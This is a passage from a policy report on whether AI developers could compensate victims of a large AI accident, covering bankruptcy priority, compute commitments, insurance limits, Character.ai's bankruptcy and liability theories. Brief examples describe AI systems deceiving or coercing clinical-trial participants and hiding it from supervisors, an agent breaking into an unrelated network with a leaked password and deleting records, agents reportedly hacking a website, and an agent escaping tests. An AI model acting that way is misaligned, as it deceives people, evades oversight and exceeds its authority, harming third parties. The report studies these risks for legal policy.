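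The trust had received $450 million by then and, according to Reorg's *Case summary Mallinckrodt files*, was still owed $1.275 billion. It accepted a final $250 million, about 20 cents on the dollar, which brought its total to $700 million, or 41 percent of the original promise. The trust's lawyer, David Molton, called the decision to allow the cut "particularly gruesome", according to Bloomberg Law's *Mallinckrodt Trust Says 'Gruesome' Deal Was Best It Could Do*.

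The trustees had little bargaining power because the trust was an unsecured creditor. In Opioid MDT II's *Statement on Behalf of the Trustees of the Opioid Master Disbursement Trust* (2023), they said that about $3.5 billion of other debt would rank ahead of the trust and that they preferred a certain payment now to uncertain payments later. Insurance Journal's *Court OKs Mallinckrodt Restructuring, $1 Billion Cut to Opioid Settlement* (2023) reports that the company's adviser valued the reorganised business at about $2.95 billion. That valuation supports the trustees' decision, because lenders with prior rights could have taken all of that value under a strict order of payment.

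Those lenders became Mallinckrodt's owners. Lenders with the first claim on its assets received 92.3 percent of the new shares, and those with the second claim received the rest (Mallinckrodt, 2023). The trust got rights to a small stake in any recovery, but they would pay out only if a new share was worth more than $99.36, and the adviser's valuation implied a price of about $61. The rights were due to expire in November 2027, and most kinds of takeover would cancel them without payment.

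Mallinckrodt is a weaker example of wrong-way risk than AIG or PG&E, because the fall in Acthar's sales had little to do with opioids and was mostly what Liang and colleagues call background risk. The opioid debt did contribute to the second bankruptcy. The judge who approved it cited $1 billion of coming payments to the trust among the company's reasons for filing. A developer that promised to pay for an accident over ten years would expose its victims to background risk as well as wrong-way risk, since a competitor's better model could ruin the developer long after the public had forgotten the accident.

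The US government and the states fared better over a separate $260 million settlement, which resolved claims that Mallinckrodt had overcharged public health insurance for Acthar. The settlement gave the federal government additional rights if the company went bankrupt again before it finished paying. Mallinckrodt cut its opioid payments by $1 billion but committed to paying the Acthar settlement in full.

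## What frontier developers could pay after a large harm

Mallinckrodt's opioid trust accepted less than it was owed because lenders with stronger claims could have taken the whole business. Victims of an AI developer would also have to compete for its money, above all with the companies that supply its computing power. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to a securities filing of November 2, 2026, which Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million.

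At that rate, the commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue. They look more manageable if the company keeps growing as it has since the same quarter of 2025, when its revenue was only $1.4 billion. But a serious accident could end that growth and leave the commitments in place.

Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $23.3 billion. Most of this was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and such charges do not normally use up cash. The notes could still reduce what victims receive. Lenders will want shares while the shares are valuable, and shareholders rank behind victims. But if an accident made the shares worthless, any lender whose notes had not yet converted would remain a creditor and claim part of the reserve. Many such notes convert automatically when a company goes public, which would remove this problem.

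### How much cash a year of losses would use

Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.6 billion. If an accident halved its revenue and its costs stayed the same, it would lose about $9.1 billion a quarter, or $36 billion a year. To pay $20 billion in damages at the end of that year, it would need to start the year with about $56 billion in cash, not counting any repayments to lenders. If it could cut its costs by 25%, it would need about $39 billion.

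The developer's costs would probably fall somewhat, because a company with fewer customers needs less computing. Some recorded costs, such as shares given to staff, use no cash. But the developer would also have to pay lawyers and repair whatever had gone wrong.

### Why market value is not a reserve

A company's market value is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. Investors own those shares, so the company can't use them to pay a claim, and it receives nothing when one investor sells to another. According to its prospectus, Anthropic will receive the money from the new shares it sells, but none from shares that existing holders sell in the same offering. The October version leaves the price and the number of shares blank.

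Cash from a share sale counts towards the reserve only while the company still has it, and Anthropic is raising money largely to fund its heavy spending. A developer could instead arrange a line of credit in advance. But banks often keep the right to refuse a loan if the borrower's business has seriously deteriorated, so the credit might be unavailable after the kind of accident it was meant to cover.

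Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with those of people its conduct materially affects. This duty could help them justify a voluntary payment to victims. But victims cannot enforce the duty under Delaware law, and the company's status would not give them higher priority in a bankruptcy.

### Which commitments a developer could cancel

A developer may be able to escape some of its commitments cheaply. A contract might let it cancel for a fee, or might bind it only once the supplier has finished building a data centre. American bankruptcy law also lets a company reject a contract it no longer wants. But the supplier can then claim damages, normally as an unsecured creditor with the same priority as the victims.

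The supplier's damages are roughly the contract price, minus the costs it avoids and whatever it earns by reselling the capacity. If other developers are short of computing power, the supplier may lose little. But if the accident has frightened people away from AI in general, the capacity could go unused and the claim could be very large.

The next table assumes that victims claim $20 billion from a $20 billion reserve and that the only other creditors are suppliers with rejected contracts. The percentages are illustrative.

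| Suppliers' damages, as a share of $895 billion | Suppliers' claims | Victims collect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $20 billion |
| 1% | $9.0 billion | $13.8 billion |
| 10% | $89.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 25% | $223.8 billion | $1.6 billion |

Suppliers that the developer still needs would do better than this. If the developer keeps running its models during the bankruptcy, it must pay for the computing it uses in that period before it pays victims. To keep an old contract, it must also pay in full what it already owes under that contract. Landlords do worse, because the law limits their claim for a broken property lease to between one and three years' rent. That limit would not normally apply to a contract for cloud computing.

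### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI's public figures are older than Anthropic's. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025 and used up about $8 billion of cash. The company was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. Three months earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. These two totals cover different periods, but the gap suggests OpenAI could postpone or drop part of the $1.4 trillion.

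Microsoft is both a major shareholder in OpenAI and one of its biggest suppliers. In October 2025, when Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from it. If OpenAI went bankrupt, Microsoft would rank behind the victims as a shareholder, but it could claim alongside them as a supplier with a broken contract.

Google and Microsoft could pay much more than either startup because most of their income comes from other products. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mainly from advertising. Microsoft made about $102 billion in the year to June 2025, mainly from software and cloud services. Either company could cover a $20 billion claim with ten or eleven weeks of profit. Both are spending heavily on data centres, but they could slow construction to pay a debt.

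Google's and Microsoft's reserves also carry less wrong-way risk. Advertisers would probably keep buying space on Google after an accident with one of its AI agents. But both companies have built AI models into their search engines and office software, and a fault there could damage their main business. Their reserves only help people with a claim against Google or Microsoft, because owning shares in Anthropic or OpenAI does not make either investor liable for an accident at the startup.

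### The insurance developers hold

A dollar of liability insurance can be worth more to victims than a dollar of the developer's cash, because the policy pays the people whose claims it covers, while all unsecured creditors share the cash. Suppose again that suppliers claim $89.5 billion, victims claim $20 billion and the reserve is $20 billion. Another $1 billion of cash would bring the victims about $180 million, while $1 billion of insurance would bring them about $850 million. The insurance would bring them less if the developer's legal costs came out of the same policy limit.

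Developers appear to have little insurance for a large accident. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Another person familiar with the policy disputed that figure but agreed that the cover was far too small for the lawsuits OpenAI faced. Cover of $300 million would pay 1.5 percent of a $20 billion claim, though OpenAI may have bought more since.

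Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the liabilities that AI incidents could create, as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Anthropic also says there may be no single insurer with the capacity to provide enough coverage.

Anthropic could afford the part of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance did not pay, since the whole settlement equals about eight days of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A $20 billion claim would be 13 times as large, and Anthropic's uncapped indemnities to its customers could add to the amount it owes.

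Trout describes which policies might cover smaller accidents. Insurance for professional errors might pay if a developer's agent wrote faulty code or made a payment in breach of a contract. General liability insurance might pay if an agent built into a physical product injured someone. A few cyber policies might pay if an agent created a security hole. Hardly any of these policies mention AI, but courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. Insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to pay for most of the AI accidents so far.

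Trout expects much less help with a catastrophe. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. The infrastructure exclusion could apply to the cyberattack that AI executives reportedly expect, and perhaps to the payments network example.

A policy also limits what it pays for any one mistake, however many people sue. Trout gives the example of a company with a $5 million per-claim limit whose data breach affects 100,000 customers. If they file 50 lawsuits, the insurer still pays at most $5 million, because all the lawsuits come from the same breach.

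### Why insurers are pulling back

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies. Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the industry, wrote them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and some other harms, such as defamation, if they arise from generative AI. The exclusions are optional, so their effect depends on how many insurers use them.

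The exclusions may affect developers' customers even more than the developers. If a clinic's chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice and the clinic's policy has the exclusion, the clinic must pay the damages itself or try to recover them from the developer. Under the standard terms, it would usually recover no more than a year's fees.

In the 2010s, some insurers discovered that their ordinary property and casualty policies exposed them to losses from cyberattacks, which they had not considered when they set their prices. The industry called this problem "silent cyber", and some insurers now warn of "silent AI". A few have begun to sell policies that cover AI explicitly, which lets them charge for the risk.

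Insurers particularly fear many claims from one cause. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company whose AI agent made a bad mistake, but not thousands of losses at once from an AI provider's error. Covering hospitals, shops and law firms in different countries does not spread the risk if they all use the same model.

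American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of surplus, meaning their assets minus their expected debts. Trout estimates very roughly that they have promised $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover, or about 27 to 41 times their surplus. They can safely promise this much only because most policies never pay out in full in the same year.

Trout estimates that insurers could cover a single company for at most about $20 billion. The largest individual policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, appear to be in the low billions, and some companies combine several policies. The estimate is based on industries that insurers know well, and they would probably offer an AI developer much less. If one accident led to claims against several developers, the same insurers might have to pay on all of their policies at once.

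### Which developers could survive a $20 billion claim

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. Trout asks whether AI developers would be judgment-proof against a $20 billion claim. That amount is the estimated limit of commercial insurance, not a forecast of how much harm AI will do.

Trout considers it extremely unlikely that such a claim would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. In mid-2025, each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the low trillions. Trout treats any one of these facts as almost decisive, but a high market value can disappear, and most revenue goes to cover costs. The companies' large profits from products that an AI accident might not harm are better evidence that they could pay.

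The startups' assets are mainly software, brands and skilled staff. Staff can leave quickly, especially in California, where noncompete clauses are void. Software and brands may sell for little after a failure. Trout concludes that a sudden $20 billion claim could plausibly bankrupt many startups in the next few years and leave victims with only part of what they were owed. Anthropic was a possible exception because it might raise more money if investors were not "spooked". OpenAI might do the same, but its investors might instead try to get their money out.

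These judgments are partly out of date because Anthropic's revenue has grown. Trout put it at about $2 billion a year, so a $20 billion claim equaled ten years of revenue. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, the same claim equals less than four months. Anthropic is therefore more likely to survive such a claim than when Trout wrote, but the cash calculation above still applies, and its suppliers could now claim far more.

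Trout thought xAI safer than most startups because its owner, Elon Musk, is the richest person in the world and it controlled a supercomputer with 200,000 advanced chips. Musk's fortune is weak support for a promise by xAI, since limited liability means he would not have to pay the company's debts himself. The chips could help compensate victims only if xAI owned them, which Trout could not establish, and no lender had a prior claim on them. SpaceX has since acquired xAI. SpaceX's income from rockets and satellites could also help victims, but only if their claim was against SpaceX itself.

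The $200 billion harm in the illustrative example equals about two years of profit at Alphabet or Microsoft. Either company might pay that over several years by borrowing and cutting investment, but a startup that depends on investors almost certainly could not.

### What Character.ai's victims can claim

Character.ai is much smaller than the frontier developers, but its bankruptcy is a test of what people can recover from an AI developer that fails. The best-known claim came from Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who sued in 2024, alleging that the chatbot platform was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Garcia also sued Google, and both companies agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement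 or reopen the case.

Her case was one of five that Character.ai agreed to settle, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a reprint of a CNN report. The 90 days ended about six months before the bankruptcy, so these families may already have their money. Any family still waiting for an instalment from Character.ai in October became an unsecured creditor for the unpaid amount. A solvent co-defendant such as Google can be very valuable to such a family, because it still has to pay whatever it promised.

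On August 13, 2026, two months before the bankruptcy, the law firm Gibbs Mura announced a new lawsuit in *Character.AI Charged With Teen Mental Health Harm in Lawsuit* (2026). The suit alleges that Character.AI's chatbots can cause or contribute to addiction, depression, self-harm and sexual exploitation. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) had sued in January, alleging that the company marketed a dangerous product as harmless entertainment.

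The bankruptcy filing automatically paused private lawsuits against the company. A state can usually continue a case to enforce its consumer protection laws, but it can't collect money from the company outside the bankruptcy. The families' injury claims normally rank alongside the company's unpaid bills. Families whose cases have not reached trial also have to establish what they are owed, which can take longer than selling the company.

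Character.ai's bankruptcy auction on December 1 produced two winning bids. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's announcement, reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC offered more than $32 million for the chatbot platform and Disney offered $20 million for a licence and certain other assets. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash. Together, the bids would bring in at most $44.7 million in cash, less than 5 percent of the company's $1 billion valuation in 2023. A judge is due to consider the sales on December 7 and 8.

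Victims will not receive all of this money, because the costs of running the business and of the bankruptcy are paid first. At the rate of its August losses, the company would lose another $21 million to $24 million between the bankruptcy filing and December 31, the planned completion date for the sales.

The sale of the platform also includes 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure. Bankruptcy law generally requires someone to pay the arrears on a contract before it can pass to a buyer, so those suppliers should receive everything they are owed. This rule doesn't help injured users, because they have no contract that the buyer needs.

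Character.ai had more than $50 million in debt when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In a hypothetical case where $25 million is left for unsecured creditors, businesses claim $50 million and injured users win another $50 million, both groups would get 25 cents on the dollar. Any liability insurance could increase what the families receive.

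Character.ai once had access to far more money. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google made a deal to license the company's technology and rehire its founders. The Wall Street Journal reported that year that Google had paid about $2.7 billion. Much of the money went to buying out shareholders.

Families also can't expect to recover their losses from the platform's future income. The company is selling its assets free and clear of existing claims, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, signed a contract in November that also requires a court order clearing it of liability for "any user interactions" before the sale. The 42 state attorneys general who object to the sale are mainly concerned with what happens to users' private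 conversations. If the judge approves the order in that form, a teenager harmed in 2025 will have no claim to what the new owner earns from the chatbots.

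## Why a developer that cannot pay in full may take too little care

A company's lack of money can leave its victims unpaid and can also make accidents more likely. Nobody can collect more than the company has, so once an accident is bad enough to take everything it owns, a far worse one would cost it no more. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how this limit affects a company's spending on safety.

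### How limited assets reduce care

Suppose a company spends x on care, and that more spending lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). An accident causes harm h, and the company has assets y. Under strict liability it must pay for the harm whether or not it was careless, but it can't pay more than y. It therefore chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) · min(h, y)

The cost to society, which includes the harm that nobody pays for, is

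x + p(x) · h

The two are equal only if the company can pay for all the harm. Suppose an accident would cause $100 billion of harm, and spending $2 billion on care would cut its probability from 10 percent to 5 percent.

| $ billion | Expected cost without the spending | Expected cost with the spending |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 10 | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| Company with assets of 30 | 3 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 |
| Company with assets of 40 | 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
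| Company with assets of 60 | 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

Society would gain $3 billion from the spending, but a company with $30 billion would lose $500 million, so it does not spend. The company would come out ahead only if it had more than $40 billion.

Most companies can also vary how much care they take. If the probability of an accident is 0.1/(1 + x), where x is the company's spending on care in billions of dollars, the best amount for society would be about $2.2 billion. A company with $30 billion would spend about $0.7 billion, and one with $10 billion or less would spend nothing. Shavell proved the general result that care is zero for the poorest companies and then rises with assets.

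In his model, care takes effort but no money. If the company instead pays for care out of the assets that victims would claim, victims can collect at most y − x, so they bear part of the cost of care. In the example, this lowers the turning point slightly, from $40 billion to $38 billion. Trout notes that this effect matters less when the accident is rarer.

Limited assets also distort the decision whether to release a product. A company with $30 billion expects to pay $3 billion in damages if it releases a model without the extra care. It would therefore release the model for a profit of $5 billion, even though the release would cost society at least $7 billion.

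A negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it was careless, can encourage more care. If courts treat the $2 billion of spending as sufficient care, a company that spends it owes nothing after an accident, so the people harmed get no compensation from it. The company with $30 billion would then rather spend $2 billion than face expected damages of $3 billion, and the turning point falls to $20 billion.

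Companies have little reason to solve this problem by buying insurance. If a company did not take the extra care, a fair premium for full cover against the accident would be $10 billion. Without insurance, the company with $30 billion would expect to pay only $3 billion, so the other $7 billion of the premium would cover losses that now fall on victims. This is one reason Shavell (2005) examined compulsory insurance in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

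The problem extends beyond catastrophes. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies Shavell's argument to AI legal services, because many providers are young companies with limited funds and potential liability far greater than their assets. Trout reviews studies of environmental damage that find strong evidence that companies take less care when they could not pay for the harm.

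### Deterrence without compensation

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues that a developer that cannot pay in full has too little reason to prevent harm, and that its victims receive too little compensation. Either problem can occur without the other. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose work Trout discusses, pointed out that the owners of a failed company lose its future profits as well as its current assets. The prospect of losing those profits gives owners a reason to prevent harm even if victims would receive nothing.

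Suppose a developer is worth $60 billion, mostly because investors expect large profits, and an accident would leave only $5 billion for victims. Its owners' expected cost is $6 billion without the extra care and $5 billion with it, including the $2 billion the care costs, so they pay for the care. The next table compares this developer with one that holds $30 billion in cash, all of which would remain after an accident.

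| | Developer with $30 billion in cash | Developer worth $60 billion, mostly expected profits |
|---|---|---|
| Spends $2 billion on care | No | Yes |
| Chance of an accident | 10% | 5% |
| Victims receive after an accident | $30 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected harm | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected harm left unpaid | $7 billion | $4.75 billion |

People at risk are better off with the second developer before an accident, although anyone harmed in one would much rather have a claim against the first.

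The second developer's incentive to take care comes mainly from customers and investors, whose departure destroys $55 billion of its value. Liability takes only the last $5 billion. If customers and investors would stay after an accident that harmed only third parties, much of this incentive disappears. Trout finds that market pressure generally prevents harm to a company's own customers better than harm to third parties, for whom liability matters more.

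A developer's owners also gain less from taking care if another company's accident could wipe out their company's value anyway. If there is more than a one in three chance that a rival's accident will ruin the whole industry, the $2 billion is no longer worth spending for the owners of the $60 billion developer. Trout describes a similar problem among American nuclear operators, who realised after Three Mile Island that one careless plant could ruin them all. They set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer now uses the institute's findings to set premiums.

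Even a very valuable company has too little at stake in the largest catastrophes. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. If an AI system caused that much harm, the owners of a developer worth $200 billion could lose at most 1.25 percent of the cost of the harm.

### The race for market share

Safety work can slow a developer down, and falling behind can also destroy the company. For the developer worth $60 billion, the extra care brings a net gain of $1 billion. If the delay raises the chance of a fatal loss of market share by more than about 1.7 percentage points, the expected cost of the delay exceeds that gain. A higher valuation can make the owners more willing to accept delay, but only up to a limit. If an accident would destroy the whole company, however valuable, they will not accept an increase of more than 5 points in the risk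 of a fatal loss of market share, because care lowers the risk of an accident by only 5 points.

Evans and Gilpatric similarly found in their model that a company may take even less care than Shavell's model predicts when it is more likely to fail from poor profits than from an accident. When an accident is the greater threat, the company may take more care than is efficient. Trout argues that most AI startups are more likely to fail from poor profits, because they spend heavily and will lose their investors if they stop growing.

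Competition encourages some safety work, such as reducing common errors, because customers want models that make fewer mistakes. It is much harder to win customers by preventing a catastrophe that has never happened. As evidence that developers neglect such risks, Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of superhuman AI. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70 percent said that safety research should have a higher priority. These are signs of neglect, but they don't show how much of it competition caused.

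A developer that would prefer to slow down may still see no point in doing so alone. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who hesitated over advanced AI and humanoid robots before concluding that "it's happening whether I do it or not." Liability law has difficulty correcting this. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) gives an example in which Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, OpenAI responds by taking less care, and its next system causes harm. A court would not hold Meta liable for that harm, even though publishing the model contributed to the race.

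### Short careers and hopes of rescue

The people who decide how much to spend on care may leave long before an accident. Suppose the 10 percent risk is spread evenly over ten years, so that the $2 billion lowers each year's risk by half a percentage point. A manager who expects to leave in three years and ignores everything after that would value the reduction at $900 million. Such a manager would find the spending worthwhile only if they expected to stay for almost seven years.

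Founders often stay longer and own many shares, but Trout notes that they tend to be overconfident. A founder who believed the risk was half its true size would value the care at $1.5 billion and would not pay $2 billion for it. Competition may favour overconfident founders, since the developer willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is likely to underestimate the danger most.

A government rescue can also weaken the incentive to take care if it protects the owners. If they expect the state to save their investment after one accident in three, the care is worth only $2 billion to them, which is what it costs. A rescue that pays victims but wipes out shareholders would leave the incentive intact, because the owners would still lose everything.

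Trout thinks a rescue is becoming more likely as politicians come to see AI as essential to the economy and national security. The government could also help with cheap loans, contracts or emergency services that the developer would otherwise have to pay for. But a public backlash could make a rescue politically impossible, and Trout's brief review of the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill suggests that such help was quite limited then.

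Several weak pressures can together outweigh the benefit of care. The developer worth $60 billion would still spend the $2 billion if it had a 15 percent chance of rescue, or if the delay added 1 percentage point to its risk of losing the race, but not if both were true.

Trout concludes that limited assets are not the main reason major AI developers take too little care, reversing the view in Trout's earlier work. This is partly because Trout doubts that Musk or OpenAI's Sam Altman would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash at all times. That is plausible if the companies' owners already have hundreds of billions at stake. But the cash would matter a great deal to victims, even if it didn't change the chance of an accident.

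### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

No court could collect enough money to cover the harm from a large enough catastrophe, and the worst catastrophes might leave no courts at all. Weil, a law professor, therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a developer was risking a catastrophe. The developer would pay these damages on top of compensation for the victims' losses.

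In Weil's example, an AI system has trouble recruiting for a clinical trial, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and conceals this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 people, each of whom loses $100,000. Ordinary damages are $10 million. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. It therefore awards each victim another $20 million.

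Without punitive damages, a developer with $30 billion expects to pay only $60 million for the catastrophe, or 0.2 percent of its assets. Better testing that cost $500 million and halved the risk would save the developer only $30 million. Under Weil's rule, the saving could be $1 billion, because a developer with a safer system would owe lower punitive damages after a smaller accident.

This assumes that the smaller accident is certain to happen. If it has only a one in five chance, an award of $2 billion costs the developer just $400 million on average. The court would have to award $10 billion to make the developer expect to pay for the whole risk. The rarer the smaller accident, the larger the award has to be:

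| Chance of the smaller accident | Punitive damages needed | Expected payment by a developer with $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 20% | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| 5% | $40 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 1% | $200 billion | $0.3 billion |

In the last two rows, the developer cannot pay the punitive damages either, so it may again take too little care. Weil accepts that the proposal works poorly if such "warning shots" are unlikely, but sees no strong reason to think they are.

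The formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* divides the catastrophic risk among the people harmed in smaller accidents. Each plaintiff's punitive damages are

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, which is $2 billion in the clinical trial. C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the total loss the developer could have expected from smaller accidents. If C_T accounts for the chance that no such accident happens, the formula produces the larger awards in the table. But Weil suggests estimating C_T from the harm the system has actually done, which would make the awards too small whenever the accident was unlikely.

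The last fraction gives more weight to accidents that are closely related to the catastrophe. E_P measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and E_A is the average of E_P across all the smaller accidents. Suppose half the expected losses come from deception, with E_P equal to 1, and half from billing errors, with E_P equal to 0.2. The average is 0.6, so the victims of deception would receive about $1.67 billion of the $2 billion and the victims of billing errors about $330 million.

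The proposal is meant to deter harm, but it does nothing to compensate the victims of a catastrophe. Each person who lost $100,000 in the trial would receive $20.1 million, and the developer would have $2 billion less to compensate anyone it harmed later.

### Objections to Weil's proposal

A small accident may reveal little about the risk of a large one. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) argues that accidents correlated with catastrophic risk could be hard to find. Developers might also learn to prevent smaller accidents without making a catastrophe less likely, for example by training a system not to deceive people in clinical trials while leaving the cause of the deception in place. In a discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a danger and replies that courts should give heavy weight to the last fraction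 in the formula. That would help only if experts could distinguish precautions that reduce the risk of catastrophe from those that only prevent smaller accidents.

Courts would also have to estimate N, and small differences in the estimated risk could greatly change the damages. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent, punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Trout predicts in an earlier paper that estimates would vary widely from court to court, and that developers might consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil suggests that experts could test whether a model is capable of causing each kind of catastrophe, then estimate how likely it would be to do so. If a model had a 5 percent chance of being capable and a 1 percent chance of acting on that capability, the risk would be 0.05 percent. The sum of these risks would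 be a minimum estimate, because the experts might overlook other ways a catastrophe could happen.

Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of it, and that a jury would know more than a regulator because it would have seen how the system failed. But this advantage is limited, because under Weil's own rules N must reflect what a reasonable developer could have known when it trained or released the system. The jury can't raise the probability because an accident happened later. The accident can only help experts decide which dangers to examine. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, reject a tax on AI risk because nobody can feasibly measure that risk in advance, and the same difficulty applies to N.

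Punitive damages also face serious legal obstacles. American courts award them only for malicious or reckless conduct, which victims of AI accidents could rarely prove. Weil knows of no precedent for basing an award on a catastrophe that did not happen. Courts have also hesitated to approve punitive damages many times larger than the victims' losses, because constitutional due process limits arbitrary punishment. In the clinical trial, punitive damages would be 200 times the victims' losses. Weil replies that some precedents support high multiples, and that an accepted purpose of punitive damages is to deter conduct that ordinary damages deter too little.

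State courts could relax the requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages, but Weil acknowledges that they could not do so for AI alone. A legislature could, but it could not remove the constitutional limit on those damages. Weil was still advocating punitive damages in February 2026, when Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) announced a talk that combined them with strict liability and compulsory insurance. The insurance would matter most for developers who expect no warning shots, because they would have to persuade an insurer that their system was safe enough to cover before they could use it.

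## Liability rules that decide what a developer owes

A victim can collect from a developer, even one with $50 billion in cash, only once a contract, a settlement or a court has created a debt. People without a contract usually depend on the courts. The value of their claim is the chance of winning multiplied by the amount they could then collect.

A new liability rule can improve either figure. The table assumes that victims have a 30 percent chance of winning if they must prove carelessness and a 90 percent chance if they don't have to. It compares an $8 million claim against a solvent developer with the $20 billion payments outage. The outage victims all win or lose together, and if they win, they collect $4 billion from a reserve they share with other creditors.

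| Rule | Expected payment on the $8 million claim | Expected payment after the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Victims must prove carelessness | $2.4 million | $1.2 billion |
| Victims need not prove carelessness | $7.2 million | $3.6 billion |
| Victims must prove carelessness, but damages double | $4.8 million | $1.33 billion |

Easier proof triples the value of both claims. Doubling the damages doubles the value of the small claim but adds only 11 percent to the large one, because the outage has already exhausted the reserve. Neither change gives the developer more money, so any gain for victims of the outage comes at the expense of the developer's suppliers and bondholders.

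### What a victim must prove after a break-in

A travel company asks an AI agent to collect its rivals' prices. The agent finds a leaked password, enters the network of a food wholesaler unrelated to the task, and deletes its order records. The wholesaler spends $2 million on repairs and loses $6 million in sales. It has no contract with the travel company or the agent's developer.

The wholesaler can't sue until it finds out whose agent caused the harm. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked a German website and turned it into a message board for each other. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the hack for weeks and kept quiet. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report some incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that cases like this could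 go unreported if regulators interpret the duty narrowly.

Under negligence, the wholesaler must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, took too little care, and so caused the loss. The duty is in doubt because American courts often reject a stranger's claim for purely financial loss, and they disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. The wholesaler might therefore recover $8 million, only the $2 million for repairs, or nothing.

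Courts often decide whether a developer was careless by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. If stopping agents from using leaked passwords costs $1 million a year and prevents $5 million of expected harm, a developer that doesn't do it looks careless. But the evidence a claimant needs is in the developer's test results and logs. A court can order the developer to hand these over, so *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), model legislation from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, overstates the difficulty when it calls this burden of proof impossible. Still, paying experts to interpret the documents could use up much of an $8 million claim.

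Under product liability, the wholesaler must show that the agent was a product, that it was defective when the developer released it, and that the defect caused the loss. The wholesaler need not prove carelessness, but when the alleged defect is in the design, many American courts ask whether a safer and affordable design was available, and answering that takes much of the same evidence as proving carelessness. American courts have also often treated software as a service rather than a product. In 2025, a federal judge let Megan Garcia pursue product liability claims over the design of Character.ai's app, but other courts need not follow that ruling. An agent that escapes during a developer's own tests, as in the Hugging Face case, is even harder to treat as a product because the developer has not sold it.

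Under strict liability, the wholesaler must show only that the agent broke in and caused the loss. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, compares this to the law on tigers in many places, which makes owners pay for injuries even if they took precautions. American courts apply similar rules to blasting and other abnormally dangerous activities, but a court would have to decide that running AI agents is one of them. It would also have to decide whether the lost sales count, because removing the need to prove fault doesn't settle which losses a stranger can recover.

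### Proposals to make developers liable

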